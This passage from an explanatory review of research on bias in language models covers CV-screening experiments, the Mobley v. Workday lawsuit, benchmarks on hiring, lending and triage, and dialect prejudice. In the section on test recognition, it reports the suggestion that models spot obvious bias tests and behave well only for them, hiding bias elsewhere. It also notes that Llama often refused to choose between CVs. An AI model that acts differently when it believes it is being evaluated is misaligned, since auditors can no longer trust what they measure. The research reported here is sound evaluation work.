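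The callback rate is the share of the 20 runs in which the model picks the test applicant, so 13 picks give a rate of 65%. A high rate may simply mean that the test applicant suits the job better than the rival. Bone and colleagues therefore used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others constant:

callback rate = *a* × Black + *b* × woman + *c* × older + match with the vacancy + occupation + error

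"Black", "woman" and "older" are each 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. If *c* is −0.05, the older version of an applicant wins comparisons five percentage points less often than the younger one. The match term measures how much better the test applicant's title, degree and skills fit the vacancy than the rival's do.

### What changed in post-training

The table gives the averages across the ten models. The first three rows are differences in callback rate, in percentage points.

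| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants compared with White | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Women compared with men | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Older applicants compared with younger | −2.1 | −5.7 |
| Variation in callbacks explained by the match with the vacancy | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Post-training made the models' choices match applicants' qualifications more closely, but it also cut older applicants' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points. Since test applicants win roughly half of their comparisons, this means older applicants lose about one callback in 14.

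All ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 points (Qwen 3.5) to 12.7 points (GLM 4). Eight significantly favoured women and five significantly favoured Black applicants, while none significantly favoured men or White applicants. The age gap grew in eight of the ten models, so that increase doesn't depend on one or two unusual ones. But the average shift towards Black applicants almost vanishes without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had penalised Black applicants by about seven points.

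Olmo 3's intermediate versions show that its penalty for older applicants rose during supervised fine-tuning, from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1. The penalty was 9.4 points after preference training and 9.3 at the end. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in matching skills to vacancies. This is only one model, but Gadhia and colleagues found that the share of women in a smaller Olmo 3 model's stories also rose most at this stage. Nobody has yet identified which example answers cause the age penalty. Post-training hardly changed stereotypes in the sentence-pair tests described earlier, so a provider that relied on those tests could easily have missed the rise in the age penalty.

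Post-training may have brought out some of this bias rather than created it. Several base models barely responded to qualifications. Granite 4's base version gave skills almost no weight and had no age gap, whereas its post-trained version gave them a lot of weight and had a gap of ten points. Results were more mixed among the four base models that responded most strongly to skills. After post-training, the age gap grew in GLM 4 and Ernie 4.5 but shrank in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5.

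Another difficulty is that changing the graduation year changes how quickly the applicant seems to have progressed, as well as their apparent age. The older and younger versions have the same job title and skills, so a "project estimator" who graduated in 1991 seems to have taken 35 years to reach a position that someone else reached in five. A model might be penalising a career that looks stalled. Real older applicants can usually show more experience, but Bone and colleagues did not use full CVs. A test with complete job histories would show how much of the penalty remains.

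### When nine of ten models reject the same person

Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models give that person a callback rate below 50%. The number of applicants excluded in this way depends heavily on how much the models agree.

Suppose ten models each decide independently by tossing a fair coin. The chance that all ten reject an applicant is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that exactly nine do is 10 in 1,024. The chance that at least nine reject an applicant is therefore 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. If the ten models were identical, they would all reject the same half of applicants.

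The measured rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. That increase isn't necessarily bad, because the models may agree about who is better qualified rather than share a prejudice. Even ten perfect recruiters would exclude half of the applicants, since they would all pick the better person in each pair.

To separate the two, the researchers averaged each applicant's callback rate over all eight versions, which removes the effect of race, gender and age. The mean correlation between pairs of models on these averages was 0.38 higher after post-training. To measure shared bias, they subtracted the young White man's callback rate from that of each version and compared the pattern of differences across models. The correlation between these patterns rose by only 0.09, so most of the new agreement is about something other than group membership.

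Bone and colleagues think the models agree mainly because of applicants' qualifications, which is plausible given the better matching. But their measures of qualifications explain only a sixth of the variation in callbacks, so the models could also all favor something less relevant, such as famous universities. The base models' 5.6% may also be misleadingly low, because a model that always picks the first name on the list chooses the test applicant in exactly half of the runs and so never counts as rejecting anyone.

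The gap between groups is better evidence of bias, because the qualifications are the same in every version. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. For every 1,000 applicants in each age group, almost every model turned down 56 more older people than younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made exclusion more unequal. The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the worst-off group's rate to the best-off group's fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

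An employer would not see this by testing its own tool. If the tool picks 53% of younger applicants and 47% of older ones, roughly the average gap here, the ratio is 0.89, well above the four-fifths threshold. The employer also cannot tell whether the applicants it rejects are getting interviews elsewhere.

The 17.3% comes from tests in which all ten models compared the same applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy. Real applicants try for many jobs and face different rivals each time, so the figure is not the share of workers who can't find a job. It also depends on the task. When the researchers asked for a suitability rating from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two people, the post-trained models excluded about half of all applicants and the base models excluded fewer than 1%. Older applicants again fared worse.

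### Why a more accurate tool can shut more people out

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) gave this concern a theoretical basis by showing how a shared hiring algorithm could leave the labour market as a whole worse off. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when the algorithm is good. Suppose two employers each overlook 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, so only 1% of good applicants are overlooked by both. Now both employers buy the same tool, which overlooks 8%. Each makes fewer mistakes, but 8% of good applicants now have no chance at either. Neither employer has a reason to go back, since each is better off.

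Using different tools helps only if the tools make different mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that systems built from shared components can produce more uniform outcomes, though they did not study language models. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested language models on hiring and, according to Bone and colleagues' summary, found high exclusion rates even across a variety of models, with some applicants rejected by every model. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback made models' creative writing more alike, which fits the idea that post-training is a source of uniformity.

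If every employer wants the same few people, even purely on merit, those people get several offers and high pay, while others who could do the job well get no interviews. Bias then determines who misses out, because a small penalty matters most to people near the cutoff.

Bone and colleagues suggest that companies post-train models on their own data instead of the usual public datasets, and that regulators measure how closely different employers' tools agree. Few employers could do their own post-training, and one that trained a model on its past hiring might replace the shared bias with its own. A simpler step would be to remove graduation years before the model reads a CV, although a long job history also reveals a person's age.

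### Other CV tests from 2026

Other researchers have tested CV screening in different ways, and the favoured group is not always the same.

| Test | What the model decided | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bone and colleagues | Which of two applicants to interview | Younger applicants, usually women, sometimes Black applicants |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to interview one applicant | White and male names in a 2023 model; Black and female names, or neither, in later ones |
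| Castleman and colleagues | Which of two equally qualified applicants to choose | Most often women and Black applicants, with GPT-5 nearly even |
| Keita and colleagues | What salary to expect | Men |

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked 14 models for a yes or no on each. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

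Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The later results are solid, but the earlier generation includes only one model. Model size may also matter, since the gap in favour of Black names was 3.0 points in a Llama model with eight billion parameters and close to zero in one with 70 billion.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also checked whether models could recognise the better applicant, which the other studies did not. They had language models write CVs for real job adverts, then added or removed qualifications so that one CV in each pair was clearly stronger. When the CVs differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one about 90% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B less than half the time. Most of the Llama model's failures were refusals to choose. Performance fell by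 an average of nine points on real CVs from an online forum.

When two applicants were equally qualified, the models could choose neither. When an award or membership stated the applicants' race and gender, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases and members of the other groups in 24% on average. Part of this gap may come from the wording. One template was an award from the "National Association of {Demographic Group} Professionals", which sounds ordinary for Black women but odd, or even offensive, for White men. When one applicant was clearly stronger, the models made mistakes in favour of each group at similar rates. This fits the earlier finding that a model's own bias matters most when the input does not settle the answer. An employer could reduce the problem by letting its tool report a tie and having a person decide.

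Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary for 2,484 CVs, each in a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the average difference was $899. However, the versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's CVs and "empathetic" in the women's. In a smaller test where only the name, title and pronouns differed, men got higher estimates from three of four models playing a regular recruiter, but from only one of four playing a senior expert.

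These findings don't necessarily conflict. A model may invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less, so an employer that uses one model for both tasks has to test both. The findings also involve different cues. A name suggests race and gender, an award states them explicitly, and a word like "empathetic" changes the impression of the person. Keita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Testing race and gender separately could miss that pattern.

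Gao and colleagues and Castleman and colleagues both suspect that providers overcorrected in post-training, making models favour groups that earlier models had disadvantaged, but neither team tested base models. Bone and colleagues did, and their results only partly support this explanation. Their base models already favoured women by two points, and post-training added 1.1, about half of which came from one model. Whatever the cause, a tool that prefers women or Black applicants over others with identical CVs still treats people unequally.

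Of these four teams, only Bone and colleagues varied age, so the evidence for a shared age bias comes only from their experiment. The direction of the bias is unsurprising, since Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments which found that human employers discriminate against older applicants at least as much as against ethnic minorities. A model trained on human writing could have learned this bias, though that wouldn't explain why the gap grew in post-training.

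### The lawsuit against Workday

All of these experiments used invented applications or CVs from public collections. A lawsuit in California concerns real job applications, and could decide whether a company that sells screening software is liable for discrimination along with the employers that use it.

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a software company whose platform employers use to collect and screen job applications. According to his allegations, set out in Judge Rita Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that Workday's tools decide whether an application goes forward, and that they reflect employers' prejudices and rely on biased training data.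 The complaint refers to AI and machine learning in general, so it is unclear whether the tools use a foundation model.

An applicant could receive a hundred rejections because employers use similar screening models (a monoculture), but the rejections alone prove little. If each application independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 100 applications has a 13% chance of being rejected every time. If each has a 5% chance of success, the chance of 100 rejections falls to 0.6%.

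Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. In July 2024, Judge Lin agreed that Workday was not plausibly an employment agency, and found that the claim of intentional discrimination was inadequate. But the law's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents. According to the law firm Proskauer, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to its tools their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". On this theory, a vendor could be liable for a disparate impact it did not intend.

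In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Workday argued that it doesn't reject anyone. Mealey's reports in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* that Lin answered that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire. The action might cover hundreds of millions of people, but she didn't accept that as a reason to block it, because its size would be a result of the alleged discrimination itself.

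Lin allowed further claims in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

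Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. But qualifications can reveal those traits. Mobley's CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, so a single line indicates his race, gender and approximate age. The age signal in the experiment by Bone and colleagues was also just a graduation year.

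Workday and the plaintiffs now disagree over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent applicants nationwide on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject that request and break up the group bringing the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined.

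If Workday is right about this, its large customer base is less of a monoculture than it appears. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but of the roughly 600 employers covered by the plaintiffs' statements, only 112 had switched on a disputed feature. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, but the Reuters story they cite reports that share for AI hiring tools in general.

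Workday also points out that applicants describe rejection or silence from employers both with and without the features. That is weak evidence, because most applications end that way whatever the employer uses. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the features switched on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

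## The same models judging job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients

The hiring experiments used different models, CVs and questions, so they can't show whether a model treats people more fairly in one field than another. To find out, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only the decision. Several teams have done so since 2023. Most of the gaps they found are small, and none has shown that a model is more biased in one field than another.

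### Seventy decisions by one model

Anthropic ran an early test on its own model, Claude 2.0, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a language model write 96 short descriptions of people awaiting a yes-or-no decision, and kept 70. The decisions ranged from mortgages and work visas to organ transplants and dates, and "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. The researchers filled in each description with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts.

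The researchers converted the model's probability *p* of answering "yes" into log-odds, log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]. A group's discrimination score is its log-odds minus those for a 60-year-old white man. With a score of +1, a 50% chance of a "yes" for him becomes 73% for the group, but a 95% chance becomes only 98%. Two uses can therefore have the same score but very different gaps in approvals.

Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and other racial groups over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. When names rather than explicit labels indicated race and gender, the racial gaps were much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

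Across the 70 decisions, being Black almost always raised the chance of a "yes", and being older almost always lowered it or made no difference. This suggests that the direction of the bias came mainly from the model, not the use. But these uses were more alike than real ones, because every prompt was a single paragraph, whereas a loan officer also sees bank statements and a doctor sees test results.

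### Hiring, lending and triage in one benchmark

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared three fields more closely in *AgentFairBench*. They wrote profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients, and gave each profile six names typical of White, Black and Hispanic men and women.

| Field | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advance the candidate or not | Quality, from 0 to 100 |
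| Lending | Approve the loan or not | Interest-rate tier, from 1 to 5 |
| Emergency triage | Escalate the case or not | Urgency, from 1 to 5 |

Three Claude models and the small Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions. Only Llama and Claude Haiku have full results in all three fields.

An earlier draft contained a mistake that others could easily make. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores with the difference between two runs on identical input. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which was taken as evidence of bias. But six random scores usually span a wider range than two. If a model's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of four points, two runs differ by 4.5 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 10.1, a ratio of 2.25 without any bias.

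The final version tested 34 combinations of model, field and prompt style by shuffling the group labels within each profile thousands of times and checking whether the real labels produced larger differences than the shuffled ones. Four showed a significant group difference after correction for multiple tests, all in hiring. In each, White men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, Claude Sonnet advanced White men in 24 of 48 decisions (50.0%) and Black women in 31 of 48 (64.6%). The ratio of these rates, 0.77, fails the four-fifths rule, but it is based on a small number of decisions.

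Hiring may look like the most biased field here because it had 24 profiles, while lending and triage had 12 each. None of the four hiring results was significant on the first 12 profiles alone, so the tests could easily have missed gaps of the same size in lending or triage.

Some decisions also left less room for bias than others. Haiku approved 94% of the loan applications designed to be borderline, so a name could hardly improve anyone's chances. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no significant gap. This is better evidence of fair treatment, but it is evidence only against a large effect. A clinician who reviewed the triage profiles objected to the decision itself, because triage prioritizes patients rather than turning them away.

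### A reversal in charity appeals

The format of the question might affect bias more than the field does. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models either rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5 or ranked several side by side. The table compares each group with White claimants, and a plus sign means the group did better.

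| Claimants | Rated alone, in points | Ranked side by side, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (not quite significant) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

These effects are tiny. An Asian claimant would lose one place in about every 15 rankings. But the same models favoured Asian claimants in one format and penalised them in the other, so two researchers testing the same model could reach opposite conclusions. Lukk argues that this explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies, including those on hiring. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People: Evidence from LLM Experiments* also found a gap when models chose between CVs, and the gap shrank when they judged each CV alone.

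### Three ways of asking

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage. The study took 12 profiles per field from AgentFairBench and paired each with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests to rate single applications from 1 to 5, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

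The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in each field and format. None of the 36 differences was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

The ratings came closest to showing a difference.

| Field | Black applicants' rating compared with White, in points | 95% interval |
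|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending | +0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage | +0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 |

The lending result would be significant in a single test, since its interval implies a p-value of about 0.0024. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 36 tests raises that to about 0.09, which is not significant. The models may still slightly favor Black applicants when they rate people one at a time. In hiring, four of the five models had results in that direction, with an effect about half as large as in Lukk's models.

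The rankings showed no sign of a penalty, but the first estimate for Black applicants in hiring was too imprecise to show whether Lukk's finding extends to hiring. The estimate was +0.03 places, with a margin of error from −0.15 to +0.20, and a penalty of 0.067 places is well within that range.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

The detection floor is the smallest true effect that a test would find 80% of the time. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the test. An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of repeats, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out:

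detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The table gives the floors for the rankings. The last column follows from the standard errors.

| Ranking test | Standard error, in places | Detection floor | Chance of detecting a 0.067-place penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original data | 0.090 | 0.251 | 12% |
| Hiring, with extra data | 0.027 | 0.074 | 70% |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.132 | 30% |
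| Triage | 0.083 | 0.232 | 13% |

After seeing the first hiring result, Vohra and Ravikiran collected four times as many additional rankings in that field. The combined estimate was +0.008 places. They then ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out an effect of a given size. The 90% interval ran from about −0.036 to +0.052, within the test's bounds of ±0.067, which excludes a penalty as large as Lukk's.

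The 90% interval for the lending data extends 0.077 places either side of the estimate, so it could not have fit inside that range wherever it was centred. The triage interval is wider still. In both fields, the models might penalise a group as much as they do in the charity appeals, and the test would probably miss it.

Lukk's penalty of 0.067 places was for Asian claimants, but the extended hiring test compared Black applicants with White ones, so even the hiring result doesn't rule out a penalty for Asian applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, and they accept that forcing models to rank everyone without ties may have caused part of Lukk's reversal.

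They also tested their method by planting an artificial disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably detect a disparity of 0.10. They then ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Black claimants gained 0.193 points in ratings and Asian claimants lost 0.064 places in rankings, the same directions as before, but both margins of error included zero. Something about charity appeals may cause the reversal, but this evidence is too weak to show it.

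### Listing order and recognition of bias tests

Being listed first moved an applicant up 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. This was nearly twice the largest group effect in the rankings, though the margin of error is wide enough that the two could be equal. Deployers can remove most of this advantage by shuffling the order of applicants and averaging several runs.

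Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a bias that did not exist. After they reworded the hiring instructions, Black applicants averaged 3.01 points and White applicants 3.43. But they had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which had also scored lower under the original wording. With the applications balanced, Black applicants averaged 3.23 and White applicants 3.17.

To see whether models recognised the tests, the researchers showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for, both as an open question and as multiple choice.

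| How the four applications differed | Rankings with everyone tied | Called a bias test, open question | Called a bias test, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in names that signal race | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| In race and in quality | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| In quality, with all names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

Models almost always recognised a comparison of identical applications as a test. The multiple-choice figures for the other comparisons are misleading. Models chose "a test of fairness" just as often when the applications did not differ in race, so offering that answer seems to have prompted them to choose it.

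Lukk also asked models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals differed only in names, most models gave everyone the same amount. When the appeals also described different situations, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious test and behave well for it, hiding a bias that emerges in less obvious comparisons. This explanation is weakened by the fact that models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, where they had no racial preference to hide, so they may treat near-identical applications equally simply because that is sensible.

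Chance probably accounts for part of the $121 as well. When appeals describe different situations, two groups' average payments will rarely match exactly, even if the model ignores names. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Vohra and Ravikiran's control, with all names from one group, would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

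The reason for a claimant's hardship affected the payments far more than the name did. Models gave $469 more on average to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose own choices had caused it. They gave $795 more to people who were addressing a stigmatised problem, for example by getting treatment for drinking, than to people with the same problem who were not. If the circumstances that lower payments are more common in one group, a model could disadvantage that group in a way that swapping names would not reveal.

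The main lesson for earlier studies is that a model's even treatment of identical people in a side-by-side comparison is weak evidence of how it ranks people who differ. This objection applies less to tests that show a model one applicant at a time, as Gao and colleagues did with CVs. When asked openly, models never described a request about a single applicant as a bias test.

The information in a prompt can also affect whether a model shows bias. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) tested six models on 1,388 vehicle claims. No model treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt included both the claimant's name and an account of the accident, but three did with some prompts that left out one or both. A deployer that tests one version of its prompt and then uses another may get a different result.

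### Evidence of hidden bias

Some researchers argue that a model can pass tests like these and still rely on race or gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested for such reliance by changing the model's internal activations while leaving the prompt alone. They found a direction in the activations that separates feminine from masculine text. They then removed any existing signal in that direction from an applicant's profile and added a chosen amount λ, from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of the model's answer as λ changes. A slope near zero means gender makes little difference to the answer.

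In one task, models judged whether loan applicants were bad credit risks. Changing the stated gender in the prompt altered Llama 3.1 8B's average answer by only 0.7 percentage points, but the internal test gave a score of 5.1, with men judged riskier. The two numbers aren't in the same units, because one step of λ doesn't correspond to any particular change in an applicant. The direction may also encode more than gender, since the text used to find it contained many stereotyped traits.

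A further experiment, in which the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names, makes the result more convincing. With names used by only one sex, the gap was 4.3 points, close to the internal score. It fell to 1.3 points when they included all names whose bearers are at least 90% one sex, so the larger figure depends on a narrow set of names. Still, this model did respond to gender, which swapping "male" for "female" had barely revealed.

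The same method found little bias in university admissions and medical exam questions, and more in credit decisions and criminal verdicts. The exam questions had a correct answer, while in the criminal cases the only evidence was something the defendant had said. As with ambiguous pronouns and equally qualified applicants, a model has more room for bias when the facts don't determine the answer, so these results don't show that the models are fairer in medicine than in lending. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and outsiders can't run this test on commercial models whose weights are secret.

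For *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out*, Tristan Botelho and Qingyang Wang of Yale collected 26,000 GPT evaluations of start-up pitches, changing only the founder's name. GPT ranked founders from underrepresented groups last less often but did not make them more likely to win. The researchers conclude that the model avoids open discrimination without changing how it judges people, which they call "symbolic compliance". The result alone doesn't show this, because a fair model judging identical pitches would not make any group more likely to win either.

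In their other experiments, which are more relevant to real use, GPT saw a pitch together with a simulated human opinion that was biased against the founder. It corrected for open prejudice more readily than for the same bias phrased as a business criticism, but neither correction was large. This could matter wherever a model reads a manager's notes. Part of the difference is understandable, since a criticism of a business plan may be correct and a model can't easily tell when prejudice is behind it.

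Word-association tests also find bias that direct questions miss. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one in which a model assigns words to one of two groups. The score is the sum of the shares of each set of words assigned to the stereotyped group, minus 1. A hypothetical model that assigned 80% of career words to men and 70% of family words to women would score 0.5. According to the paper, models with little bias on explicit tests had shown systematic bias on this one, and letting them reason before answering reduces it in some cases. Reasoning may reduce gaps in decisions too. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

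Warning a model against discrimination may not reduce its bias when the prompt includes realistic detail. Tamkin and colleagues removed most of Claude 2.0's bias by adding a statement to the prompt that discrimination is illegal. But Morla and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which such statements worked in simple hiring tests and stopped working once the prompts included realistic context.

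### Comparing one field with another

The strongest hint of a difference between fields is in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, where Black applicants gained 0.045 points in lending and Black patients gained 0.003 in triage. If the two estimates are independent, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 60 tests. But nobody planned this comparison, and the 36 results allow many others. The difference is also only 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

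A statistically significant gap in hiring and a nonsignificant one in lending don't show that the two fields differ. Researchers would have to test the difference between the two gaps, using the same number of profiles in each field and equally difficult cases. That difference includes the uncertainty in both estimates. If their standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so each field needs twice as many cases to measure the difference as precisely as a single gap.

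Age is the most obvious attribute to test next. Claude 2.0 seldom favoured older people in its 70 decisions, and all ten post-trained models in the hiring test by Bone and colleagues preferred younger applicants. Neither AgentFairBench nor Vohra and Ravikiran varied age, and nobody has yet run a comparable test of it on current models across hiring, lending and triage.

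## Dialect and accent

An employer can delete the name and graduation year from a CV before a model reads it, but the wording of a cover letter can still show where the applicant grew up, and often their ethnicity or class. The same is true of a complaint to a landlord. Tests that swap names can't detect bias based on dialect, because both versions of a profile contain the same prose.

Language models encode the dialect of a prompt even when nobody asks them to identify it. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gave nine models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American Language (also called African American English). A simple classifier could tell from a model's activations which version the model had been given, with at least 99% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain information about dialect, but not that this information affects the model's answers.

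People have long discriminated against others for their dialect or accent. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes how callers lose apartments, jobs or loans because of how they sound, usually without suspecting the reason. Language models learn from text written by people who share these prejudices.

### Matched texts in two varieties of English

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same person speak in two dialects and rate the speaker each time. It uses 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

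The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model assigned to words like "intelligent" and "lazy". They also compared unrelated tweets in the two varieties. This test is less controlled but closer to real life, where people who speak differently often write about different things. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. None of these prompts mentioned race.

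When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its five strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Its strongest associations with people who wrote in African American Language were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers also compared the models with four surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes from between 1933 and 2012. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers, and more negative than those in any of the surveys.

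Dialect also affected the jobs and verdicts the models chose. They linked standard English with occupations such as professor and economist, and African American Language with cook, guard and singer. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American Language and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models sentenced to death 27.7% of defendants who used African American Language and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

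These figures don't predict real verdicts, because a court wouldn't decide a case on an unrelated tweet, such as one about bad dreams. But the tweets were irrelevant to guilt in both versions, so the difference between the matched results is hard to explain by anything except dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models responded negatively to any text that departs from standard English, and found that this could not account for the stereotypes.

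### The effect of human feedback

To see whether post-training reduces the bias, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The table gives the average rating of each model's five strongest associations, from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | +1.05 |
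| Shown text in African American Language | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The openly stated stereotypes improved greatly, while the small change in the dialect associations was not statistically significant. The two models may differ in more than human feedback, so this comparison can't prove that the feedback caused the improvement. But it shows that a provider testing its model with direct questions about race could see a large improvement and miss a prejudice that had hardly changed.

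Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because developers know about open racism and train against it, whereas nobody was training against dialect prejudice. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American Language but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers. A provider may therefore improve how well a model handles a dialect without reducing its bias against people who speak it.

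### Housing, German dialects and shopping questions

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji ran a similar test on ten newer models whose weights anyone can download. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award in October 2026. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in standard American English, African American Language, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models then judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the test produced over half a million scored observations and showed that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

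The earlier comparison could not show whether a model was responding to race or to low prestige. Comparing Nigerian Standard English with Nigerian Pidgin helps separate the two, because they come from the same country but differ in prestige. A model that rates only Pidgin lower is probably responding to prestige.

Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of its output will miss it. That is a good reason to examine the probabilities, but they may not show whether the bias affects decisions. A letting agent, for example, acts on the tool's answer, and a slightly higher probability for "shady" may never change that answer.

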